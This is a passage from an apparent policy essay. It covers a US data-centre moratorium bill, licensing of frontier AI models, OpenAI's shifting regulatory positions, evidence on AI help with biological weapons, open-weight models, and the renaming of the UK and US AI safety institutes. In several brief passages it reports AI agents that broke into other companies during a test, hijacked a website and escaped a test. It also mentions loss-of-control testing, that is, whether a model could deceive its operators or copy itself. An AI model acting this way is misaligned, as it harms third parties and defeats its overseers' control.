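These conditions amount to a large part of a progressive economic programme. Even if Congress solved the problem of electricity bills, it would still have to deal with AI's effect on employment before construction could begin. The bill's preamble also differs sharply from the letter that preceded the bill. The preamble consists almost entirely of warnings from executives and scientists about lost jobs, surveillance and extinction, and it quotes the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement at length. Its only item on electricity is about a Meta data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much as New Orleans, and it has no item on water.

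Another part of the bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The United States has not yet passed such laws, so probably no country would qualify at first. The ban would not lower American households' bills. It makes more sense as a way to stop AI companies from building data centres abroad, which matters to people who worry about advanced AI or the climate.

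### Testing the fit, starting with electricity

Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) puts the average increase in household electricity prices at 31% from 2020 to 2025, compared with 4% over the previous five years. In its December letter, the group had blamed a 21.3% increase between 2021 and 2024 largely on data centres. The 31% and 21.3% figures include increases from all causes. Prices of most things rose unusually fast in those years, and fuel costs and storm damage also affect electricity bills. Finding the data centres' share requires an estimate of what bills would have been without them.

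Data centres can raise other people's bills in at least two ways. A utility may spread the cost of new lines and power stations over all its customers, and extra demand can push up the price of power. The report cites a claim by Exelon, a utility company, that exempting one 480-megawatt customer from grid charges would cost households $121 million a year, or $25.57 each (about $2 a month). Exelon has an interest in collecting those charges. Because the cost comes from the exemption, the claim is also mainly an argument for collecting them.

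The campaign's reasoning implies that some data centres could reduce bills. Food & Water Watch describes a "death spiral" in which large users leave the grid and fewer customers are left to pay its fixed costs. By the same logic, a large new user who pays a full share of these costs leaves less for everyone else to pay, if there is enough spare capacity. The effect on bills therefore depends on the data centre's location and contract. Noor mentions a Bloomberg analysis that found power costs had risen by as much as 267% in five years in some areas with many data centres, far more than the national average for households. A national halt would apply equally to those areas and to places with spare capacity.

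### Water and emissions

Food & Water Watch says that by 2028 AI data centres could use 720 billion gallons of water a year for cooling alone, as much as 18.5 million households use indoors. This is hard to reconcile with other numbers in its March report, which says that generating electricity accounts for about 71% of a data centre's water footprint, and that this came to just over 200 billion gallons nationally in 2023. If so, everything else, including cooling, took roughly 80 billion gallons. Cooling would have to increase about ninefold in five years to reach 720 billion, while the group expects data centres' energy demand to at most triple. Perhaps the 720 billion figure includes water used at power stations, in which case the group is wrong to say that the water is "just to cool" the servers.

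These numbers are estimates, and companies keep private much of the data needed to improve them. Local evidence is stronger than the national projection. According to the report, about two-thirds of the data centres built since 2022 are in regions short of water. In Mesa, Arizona, a 2019 deal let Google pay $6.08 per 1,000 gallons while residents paid $10.80. A city can correct a price like that without halting construction in rainy states.

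The halt fits the problem of emissions fairly well. Gas supplies over 40% of data centres' electricity and coal another 15%. The report cites a Reuters finding that owners postponed or cancelled 60% of planned closures of fossil fuel plants in 2025 on PJM, the grid that stretches from Washington to Chicago. Less new demand would make it easier to close such plants. But even on the high forecast that Food & Water Watch uses, data centres would account for 12% of American electricity demand in 2028, and a halt would leave existing data centres running.

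### Jobs, wealth and the pace of AI

A halt would do less to protect jobs. Ocasio-Cortez said that AI caused more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025, and the software responsible would continue to run on existing servers. A shortage of computing power would raise the price of AI and might slow its spread through offices. A halt might also concentrate the industry further, because companies that already own large data centres would face no competition from new ones, and start-ups would have to rent from them.

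A halt would slow AI development without stopping it, because companies could still improve their methods. Suppose a hypothetical company doubles its computing capacity every year, and better methods also double what it can do with each chip each year. Over three years, its effective computing grows 64-fold. With no new capacity, it would still grow eightfold. The company could also reassign chips from its customers to training. The bill does not limit training in existing data centres, so someone whose main worry is superintelligence would want other measures as well, which Sanders proposed six months later.

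| Problem | Narrower remedy | What the narrower remedy could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Tariffs that make data centres pay for the lines and power stations they need, even if they close early | Higher market prices when supply is short |
| Water | Permits that cap withdrawals, public metering and full water prices | Water used at distant power stations |
| Emissions | A duty to add clean power before connecting; limits on on-site turbines | Fossil fuel plants that the clean power could otherwise have replaced |
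| Jobs | Wage insurance, retraining or support for displaced workers | Loss of status, or of a first step into a career |
| Concentrated wealth | Taxes and competition law | Profits that companies move abroad |
| Danger from advanced AI | Rules on training and releasing the most capable models | Developers in countries without such rules |

A national halt would help with several of these problems, but it is unlikely to be the best available measure for most of them. Its supporters can reply that Congress has not passed the narrower remedies either. In Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), supporters call a moratorium leverage for democratic control of AI, not an end in itself. On that view, the halt does not have to fit each problem as long as it does enough harm to make the industry bargain. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) disputes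 this from the left, calling a block on building a "tempting shortcut" that will not produce the oversight its supporters want.

### Whether AI safety campaigners should join

Few AI safety organisations had built alliances of this kind. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that until recently PauseAI was the only major organisation its author knew of that had worked on activism or coalition-building. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise describes little cohesion between residents protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about the singularity. Some individuals have come closer to such an alliance. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI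 and an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the September bill. They supported a ban on superintelligence, not the earlier halt to construction.

The practical case for an alliance is that AI companies need land, permits, chips and grid connections, and a government can refuse any of these. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026), by veterans of social justice campaigns, makes this argument and proposes a moratorium only on new facilities and computing capacity for training the largest frontier models. This narrower moratorium would fit the danger from advanced AI better than the Senate bill, because it would spare a 25-megawatt centre that runs a hospital's software.

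Another argument for the campaign is that it could win allies. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, does not support a data-centre moratorium as good policy, but says parts of one could be tolerable if it strengthened the "anti-AI bloc" and gave the essay's author a stake in it. It points out that many people already fear data centres will take all their energy and water, and that AI safety campaigners fear something similar for "more doom-related reasons".

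Andy Masley has written extensively against misconceptions about data centres' environmental impact and is also very worried about advanced AI. Readers often ask why he does not go along with the misconceptions for the sake of AI safety. He thinks the backlash against data centres is unlikely to help safety on its own and is at best a good opportunity to get more people thinking seriously about AI, though he says he is not very confident of this.

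Masley's doubt seems justified, because the allies oppose data centres for different reasons. Suppose a company puts a data centre in a rainy region, pays for its own wind farm and power lines, and cools the servers with recycled water. That may satisfy a resident who objected because of her bills, but a campaigner who fears superintelligence has gained nothing, and the company may now find it easier to build the next one. Incompletely theorised agreements can break down in this way when circumstances change.

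A safety campaigner can honestly march beside the resident if he says openly that he is there for another reason. If he thinks the water figures are wrong and repeats them because they draw a crowd, he is taking advantage of her mistake. The LessWrong essay openly states its author's motives, but most residents at a zoning meeting have probably never read the forum where it appeared.

### Oversight, and what the states did

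Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) objects that a pause achieves little by itself, because demand for computing continues and projects already under way go ahead. It warns that residents will be angry again when the pause ends unless somebody has used the time to gather data, require disclosure and negotiate with the companies. Brookings recommends public reporting, agreements on benefits for the host community, and enforceable protection for electricity customers.

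This objection applies better to local moratoriums than to S. 4214. The bill would stop projects under construction and require quarterly public reports on each data centre's water, energy, emissions, noise and jobs. The halt would last until Congress had passed the rules the bill requires. The bill's main difficulty is that it requires so many rules at once.

State governments have mostly chosen something smaller:

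- Maine's legislature voted to bar permits until November 2027, in what would have been the first statewide moratorium. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project with strong local support.
- New York became the first state with a moratorium in mid-2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Her order tells the state's environmental department to identify possible new rules in the meantime.
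- By October, Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon had halted state permits and called for a longer moratorium, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had temporarily paused new ones.

At least 100 towns, cities and counties had approved their own pauses by late July, and at least 15 states had considered one. The Maine veto is awkward for campaigners who stress local consent, because a uniform halt overrides communities that want a data centre.

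Campaigners answer the charge of problem shopping by pointing to this local activity. Emily Wurth, Food & Water Watch's organising director, says the movement was "born at the grassroots level" among residents reacting to real harms. Jim Walsh, its policy director, said in Truthout's *As Towns and Cities Fight Off Data Centers, Calls Grow* that the movement had less to do with ideology than with communities seeing powerful companies exploit essential resources. The dates support them, since towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina had been passing temporary bans since August 2025, two months before the group's national call.

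The national group's record on rival remedies is less clear. It already wanted to end fracking and fossil fuels, and a fight over data centres gives it a new reason to oppose gas plants. In its March report, the group finds fault with every substitute for a halt that it considers. It argues that data centres that build their own power supply still push up prices, that closed-loop cooling still loses water or uses more electricity, that new wind and solar farms could have replaced fossil fuels elsewhere, and that nuclear power is dangerous and expensive. Some of these objections are sound, but a group that rejects every substitute may be attached to the halt itself. Mitch Jones, its managing director of policy, said in March that nobody had yet determined "if – not how" the industry could ever operate safely. The December letter to Congress had asked only for a halt until the government could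 enact adequate regulations. Jones said this publicly, which counts in the group's favour on disclosure.

Congress has offered the group only a weak substitute. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to shield households from higher bills, made progress in the House with broad Democratic support. Food & Water Watch's partner organisation dismissed it as nonbinding suggestions to state and local governments, and in October it praised Senator Chuck Schumer for rallying Democrats to kill it. Opposing such a weak measure is consistent with concern about household costs. New York may provide a better test in 2027, when Hochul's pause is due to end. If the state has adopted binding rules on electricity costs and water by then, campaigners who still want the halt will need to explain what problem it would solve.

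## Licences for developers of frontier models

A licensing law for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, would forbid companies to release such a model without a regulator's permission. Stricter versions would also require permission to train one. The regulator could set conditions, inspect the company and take the licence away. Each developer could go ahead once it had satisfied the regulator, whereas a moratorium stops every developer until a government lifts it.

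Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, but not for licences.

### The problems a licence suits

Most law on dangerous products works after the event, when a court makes a company pay for the harm its faulty product caused. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of having to pay is too weak when the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

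Suppose, for illustration, that one model release in a thousand causes $1 trillion of damage. The average damage per release is then $1 billion. A company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own average loss is only $100 million. It would save money on average by skipping a $200 million precaution that removed the risk, even though the benefit to society would be five times the cost. A regulator that can refuse a licence can require the precaution before granting one.

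The case for licences is much weaker for frequent, smaller harms. If a bank's AI system wrongly rejects loan applicants, they can complain or sue, evidence builds up within months, and the bank can afford to pay compensation and fix the system. An examination before release might easily miss the fault.

A licence is also more useful when nobody can undo a release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for acting early: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, users find ways round a model's safeguards, and models spread quickly. In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. Within a week people had posted its weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) on several websites, and withdrawing a licence after that would have achieved little.

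Some advocates propose a licence for wide deployment and possibly another for development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally before selling them. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 strengthened the argument for a development licence. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test, and a licence for wide deployment alone would not have covered that test.

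Shavell also thought regulation worked less well where companies understand the risks better than officials do, as frontier AI developers almost certainly do. A licensing authority that does not know which precautions work may demand the wrong ones.

### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of licensing often compare it with the approval of medicines. Anderljung and colleagues make this comparison for the deployment licence, since a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. For the development licence, they cite builders of experimental aircraft in the United States, who need a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins, which have to register and accept inspections.

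Licensing a model resembles approving a drug in that both happen before the public is exposed, but the comparison is weaker on testing. A drug has a stated use, so a trial can count how many patients recover and how many fall ill. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the worst harm might come from a handful of malicious people who find one that no tester tried. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that tests for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage and needed to become more standardised, objective and indicative of danger. Without better tests, a licensing body would have to rely heavily on its own judgement or on the developer's account.

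Coupling also helped shape American drug law. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug prices in 1959 and drafted a bill to regulate the industry more strictly. The bill was in trouble in the summer of 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had caused severe birth defects. That October, Congress passed an amended version that required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. But the problem with thalidomide was its danger, and a federal reviewer had already used the existing safety law to keep it off the American market. The disaster was therefore a poor argument for requiring tests of effectiveness, though doctors and patients have relied on those tests ever since.

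### Who wanted licences, and against what

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing of 16 May 2023 with a recorded speech about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality. He then revealed that software had imitated his voice and ChatGPT had written the words. Altman mostly stressed other dangers. In the exchanges published in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he suggested requiring a licence for models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help to create new biological agents. He also wanted tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. He discussed lost jobs as well, but didn't propose licences as a remedy.

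Anderljung and colleagues published their paper in July. Nine of its 24 authors had links to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, though according to a note, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. The group stressed biological and chemical weapons, personalised disinformation, cyberattacks and models that evade human control, and left the harms of existing systems to other policies. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and could have been excessive for the models of 2023.

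In September 2023, Blumenthal, a Democrat, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley made a broader proposal. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) quotes it as covering sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) summarises the harms the senators had in mind as violations of privacy, deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), exports to adversaries and dangers to children. The framework's five headings, as listed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, do not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

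The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill in April 2024. It would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems by the danger they posed, and developers of the more dangerous ones would have needed permits. The bill addressed "major security risks", including catastrophes, threats to critical infrastructure and AI that permanently escapes human control. Tools such as fraud detectors could have been exempted quickly. *A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in October 2024, proposed licences for training large models, running large computing facilities and some applications, as part of a plan to prevent anybody from building superintelligence for 20 years.

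| Proposal | Risks stressed | Risks left out or left to other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Manipulation, new biological agents, models that copy themselves | Lost jobs |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Biological and chemical weapons, disinformation, cyberattacks, loss of control | Harms from existing systems |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Privacy, deepfakes, exports, harm to children | Biological weapons and loss of control, to judge by the headings |
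| Center for AI Policy, April 2024 | Catastrophes, threats to infrastructure, loss of control | Bias, privacy, lost jobs |
| ControlAI, October 2024 | Superintelligence and human extinction | Most everyday harms |

Different people therefore supported licences as a remedy for quite different problems. This looks more like an incompletely theorised agreement than like Kingdon's transit supporters, who moved together from one argument to the next.

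A licence doesn't fit all of these problems equally well. Somebody who makes a deepfake of a classmate can use a small, free program that no frontier licence would cover. Blumenthal and Hawley seem to have allowed for this, since they proposed other measures alongside the licence. According to *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, their proposal would also have let people sue AI companies that breached their privacy or violated their civil rights. The right to sue suits deepfakes and privacy breaches better than a licence does.

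### OpenAI's changes of position

According to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*, Altman's "number one" recommendation for AI safety in 2023 was a licensing agency. He wanted it to be able to revoke licences. A week after the hearing, OpenAI said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without licences or audits. In June 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act. These positions are compatible, but together they would have imposed strict rules on future models and lighter ones on the products OpenAI was already selling.

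By March 2025 OpenAI was describing a different problem. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), warned in a submission to the White House's science office that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. He asked for a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government and for relief from state laws, noting that legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. Axios (2025) observed the same week that the leading AI companies had gone from begging for regulation to projecting confidence about growth and beating China.

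Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. When they asked how prior approval of models would affect America's position in the race, he said it would be disastrous. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that another party was now in power. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also saw a notable shift in stance among some of the industry's leaders.

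OpenAI moved back towards regulation in 2026. In June it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law under which a government body would evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the evaluation would be mandatory but the evaluator could not block a release. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. OpenAI had therefore accepted evaluation before release but not a government power to block it, which is the main thing a licence adds.

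On 9 September 2026, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. The problem he stated had changed again, to AI that speeds up its own development and models that violate human intentions. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment among Lehane's demands, but Lehane mentions such a gate only as something OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra. He did want governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

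### Evidence, politics or commercial interest

OpenAI's move away from licences is hard to explain by evidence that the risk had shrunk, because the company's own evidence pointed towards more risk. In February 2025, it reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, one of the dangers Altman had suggested in 2023 as a trigger for licensing. About ten weeks later, at his second hearing, he argued against prior approval.

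In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that Lehane considered roughly on a par with several American ones. This was new evidence of a possible drawback to licensing. If Chinese developers were close behind, a licence that delayed only American companies might cause the United States to lose its lead. That is a reasonable argument for reconsidering licences, but it does not explain why OpenAI went as far as favouring a voluntary scheme. The government could also have required licences for foreign models sold in America.

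A political explanation fits the dates better. President Trump took office in January 2025, and Lehane's submission in March opened with a quotation from one of his executive orders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a mood very different from that of two years earlier. That guess would explain the change in tone as well as in policy.

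The return to regulation in 2026 reveals less about motive, because all three explanations predict it:

- The evidence had changed. Lehane said OpenAI was backing some bills it had previously not endorsed because of the recent jump in capabilities, and its own agents had escaped from a test.
- Politics had changed too. Members of Congress were drafting safety bills and states were passing theirs. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported in July that the industry's push for a friendly federal law was foundering.
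- OpenAI had a commercial reason to reassure people. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report, noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Lehane openly acknowledged changing his mind, but he left some things out. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* says that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the California bills it now supported, which goes well beyond not endorsing them. His post also doesn't name Hugging Face, although he proposed requiring companies to notify anyone whose security their models breach.

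### Biological weapons as a test of the evidence

If advocates chose biological weapons mainly because the subject suits licensing, one would expect them to claim more than the evidence supported, and to keep making those claims when later evidence failed to support them. They did claim more than the evidence supported.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that the ability to help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons was "starting to emerge". They cited two experiments, both in chemistry. In one, researchers used a drug-discovery program to generate more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. In the other, an agent built on a language model would sometimes plan the production of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. The licence they discussed would not have applied to the drug-discovery program, because their definition of frontier AI excludes narrow tools. Later that month,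 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

Critics suspected that people had chosen this risk to justify limits on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn made the most detailed case in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), after checking the sources on biological risk in a Centre for the Governance of AI paper that argued against openly releasing some highly capable models. 1a3orn found that much of the evidence relied on an experiment with no control group, and that the rest relied heavily on Anthropic's account of data outsiders could not see.

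The missing control group is a serious fault. Anderljung and colleagues themselves say that a capability should count as dangerous only if it significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without the model. If volunteers find worrying information with a chatbot's help, nobody can tell what the chatbot added unless other volunteers look for the same information with an ordinary search engine.

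Researchers then ran better studies and found weaker effects. The RAND Corporation, a research institute whose president had called for licensing, reported in January 2024 that teams with access to language models did not produce significantly more viable plans for an attack than teams with the internet alone. The same month, OpenAI published a study of 100 biology students and experts in which access to GPT-4 improved answers slightly, but too little to rule out chance.

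These tests covered information and planning, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested practical work. Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks representing skills needed to produce a virus. One randomly assigned group could use leading AI models, and the other had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

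The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where the success rates of 68.8% and 55.3% narrowly missed the usual threshold for a statistically significant difference. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a large help.

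The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people finished. Even if ten people in the AI group and five in the other had completed the sequence, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial also provides little evidence about newer models or about people who already have laboratory training.

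Developers were meanwhile classifying their models as though the risk might be real. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for helping people make such weapons. That July OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies kept these precautions for models they released in early 2026. The trial's results do not contradict these classifications, which were decisions made under uncertainty.

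On the whole, this record looks more like a sincere worry that some people stated too confidently than like a pretext. RAND and OpenAI published findings that weakened the case, which they would have had little reason to do if the worry were a pretext. Still, 1a3orn was right that the evidence in 2023 was too weak to support the claims advocates based on it.

### The dispute over open-weight models

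The biological argument matters so much to open-weight developers because they might find it almost impossible to comply with a licence. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and switch the model off. Once someone downloads the weights, they can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot withdraw it. A licence that required monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model would therefore rule out publishing its weights.

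Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good that helps academic research and lowers costs, but they suggest holding back potentially dangerous capabilities until they can be released safely. They compare this to security researchers keeping quiet about a flaw until the affected company has fixed it. The analogy is imperfect because software flaws are normally fixed within weeks or months, while there may be no way to fix a model's dangerous knowledge.

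Jeremy Howard takes the opposite view in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build their own AI systems, and he commented on the frontier paper before its publication. He argues that most people would use powerful models to create and protect, and that a wide range of experts with full access would spot threats sooner than a few people inside one company. This argument is strong for software, where a defender can publish a fix overnight, but much weaker for disease, because making and distributing a vaccine takes months even after scientists have identified the pathogen.

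Companies that make DNA to order can also reduce the biological risk by checking each request against lists of dangerous sequences. These checks work whether the customer consulted an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Anderljung and colleagues recommend them as well as regulation of models. Howard prefers securing laboratory equipment to controlling the world's computers. OpenAI endorsed a Californian bill on the subject, AB 1864, in September 2026.

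OpenAI no longer presents safety as a reason to restrict open models. Lehane wrote in the same post that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. He also warned that open models would increasingly approach the frontier of the day. He did not explain how a safety rule could treat very dangerous open and closed models alike when developers can withdraw only the closed ones.

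### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance behind American laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and they gave politicians a respectable public reason to pass them. Bootleggers had a financial motive to help, because the bans closed their legal competitors. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other.

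The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in June 2023. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and the chief executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers.

Howard argued that established AI companies might profit from licensing. If models at or above the current state of the art require a licence, a newcomer needs permission to compete with those companies. They can use their best models to build better ones, while everybody else gets a restricted service. Companies would work hard to influence the licensing board, because it would decide who may build what Howard calls the most powerful technology on the planet. He thought this concentration of power could be more dangerous than the risks licensing was meant to reduce. He also pointed out that many of the frontier paper's authors had connections with OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by their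 investors.

Anderljung and colleagues had already raised much of this. They warn that licensing could centralise power, that regulators who depend on industry for expertise may come to favour it, and that governments could abuse their control. They suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply and rules to stop officials moving straight into jobs with the companies they regulate. They deserve credit for admitting these dangers, but Congress might not adopt the remedies they suggest.

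Howard would prefer to regulate how people use models rather than how companies develop them. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The attack on Hugging Face is an awkward case for this argument. He could reply that running agents in a test is a kind of use, but a law aimed at high-risk applications such as medicine would not have covered the test.

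A danger may be real even if an incumbent would gain from a licence meant to reduce it, just as Sunday drinking could be harmful even though bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday sales. A legislator who learns that OpenAI would gain from a licence has good reason to examine the licence's terms closely, but she still has to find out from people outside the company how dangerous the models are.

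OpenAI's conduct is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If licensing was a valuable barrier against competitors, the company should have kept asking for it in 2025, when it had far more money and influence than in 2023. Instead it asked for voluntary arrangements. Perhaps it decided that releasing models quickly was worth more than keeping rivals out, in which case self-interest explains both positions. But if the theory fits support for licences and opposition to them equally well, it is little help in predicting which position a company will take.

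Critics now make the same accusation about the rules of 2026. NDTV reports that people close to the White House think AI companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane says the requirements should apply only to the handful of well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. That would exempt most small companies, but not one trying to join those laboratories at the frontier.

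### The tests applied to OpenAI and to the safety groups

| Test | OpenAI | Center for AI Policy and ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Concern about dangerous AI came before the request for licences | Problem first, as far as their published aims show |
| Persistence | Dropped licences while still reporting the risk | Too short a record for the Center; ControlAI moved on to other measures too |
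| Fit | Good for severe, irreversible harms | The same, if governments can enforce the licences |
| Rival remedies | Supports several, including DNA screening | The Center added legal liability; ControlAI thinks milder rules would fail |
| Contrary evidence | Mixed | Open |
| Disclosure | Partial | Strong on the main fear |

OpenAI does not look like a problem shopper for licences, because it gave up that remedy. It looks more like one for a single national framework, which it wanted in 2025 because of China and in 2026 because of dangerous AI. The transit supporters likewise kept their remedy and changed the reason, but OpenAI's remedy changed too. The 2025 framework was voluntary and would have shielded companies from state laws, while the 2026 one was mandatory and came with support for state laws until Congress acts.

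In 2024, OpenAI published contrary evidence from a biology study with unimpressive results. But The Business Times reports that OpenAI officials knew for weeks that the company's AI agents had hijacked a German website and did not disclose it.

The safety groups stated their main fear more plainly. *A Narrow Path* makes clear that ControlAI's chief worry was human extinction from superintelligence, not privacy. ControlAI had also campaigned against deepfakes, for which it wanted a ban and legal liability, so it was not offering frontier licences as the answer to every problem with AI. The groups were weaker at comparing licences with other remedies. A licensing system can work only if officials can recognise a dangerous model, and if they can, a law banning the release of models that fail a safety test might work as well with less paperwork.

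OpenAI could resolve some of the doubt about its motives by supporting a bill that lets a government evaluator block a release. Lehane said the company expected to back legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if it would have designed the legislation differently. Giving an evaluator that power would raise the bar considerably, and OpenAI would lose some control over its own releases.

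## Government testing and outside audits of AI models

Unlike licensing, government testing of an AI model doesn't require the power to block its release. Expert testers might ask the model to break into a practice computer network, or to help with one step in making a pathogen, and then report what it could do. Britain and the United States both set up public bodies for this work in 2023. Both governments have since changed the official reason for the work and renamed the bodies, Britain once and the United States twice.

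### From safety to security in Britain

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body a broad mission, "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It set out four priorities for the first tests:

- Dual-use capabilities, meaning whether a model could help malicious people with cybercrime, weapons or disinformation.
- Societal impacts, such as biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy.
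- System safety and security, including whether determined attackers could get round a model's safeguards.
- Loss of control, for example whether a model could deceive its operators or copy itself.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as security risks. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

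Bias was the clearest omission. Ten days later, in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under one of the four priorities. The AI Safety Institute had also announced in its third progress report that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its research on societal impacts. Kyle argued more convincingly that his department dealt with bias through other programmes. A government can honestly move work from one office to another, but it should admit that the first office used to do it.

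Freedom of speech had not been one of the four priorities, so promising not to focus on it required very little change. The promise may have been meant for listeners in Washington. Kyle was speaking at the Munich Security Conference, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, accused European governments of suppressing speech that same day.

The announcement's list of risks also omitted loss of control, but Kyle had not abandoned that concern. In his written statement, he cited a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and called the institute critical to dealing with them. By 2026 the AI Security Institute described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase broad enough to cover all four original priorities.

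### Three names in Washington

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 listed eight principles. The first was that AI "must be safe and secure", which the order said required standardised evaluations. The Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

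On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. In it, Lutnick complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the tests he assigned to the centre were mostly about national security. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. It would also assess the state of international competition and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

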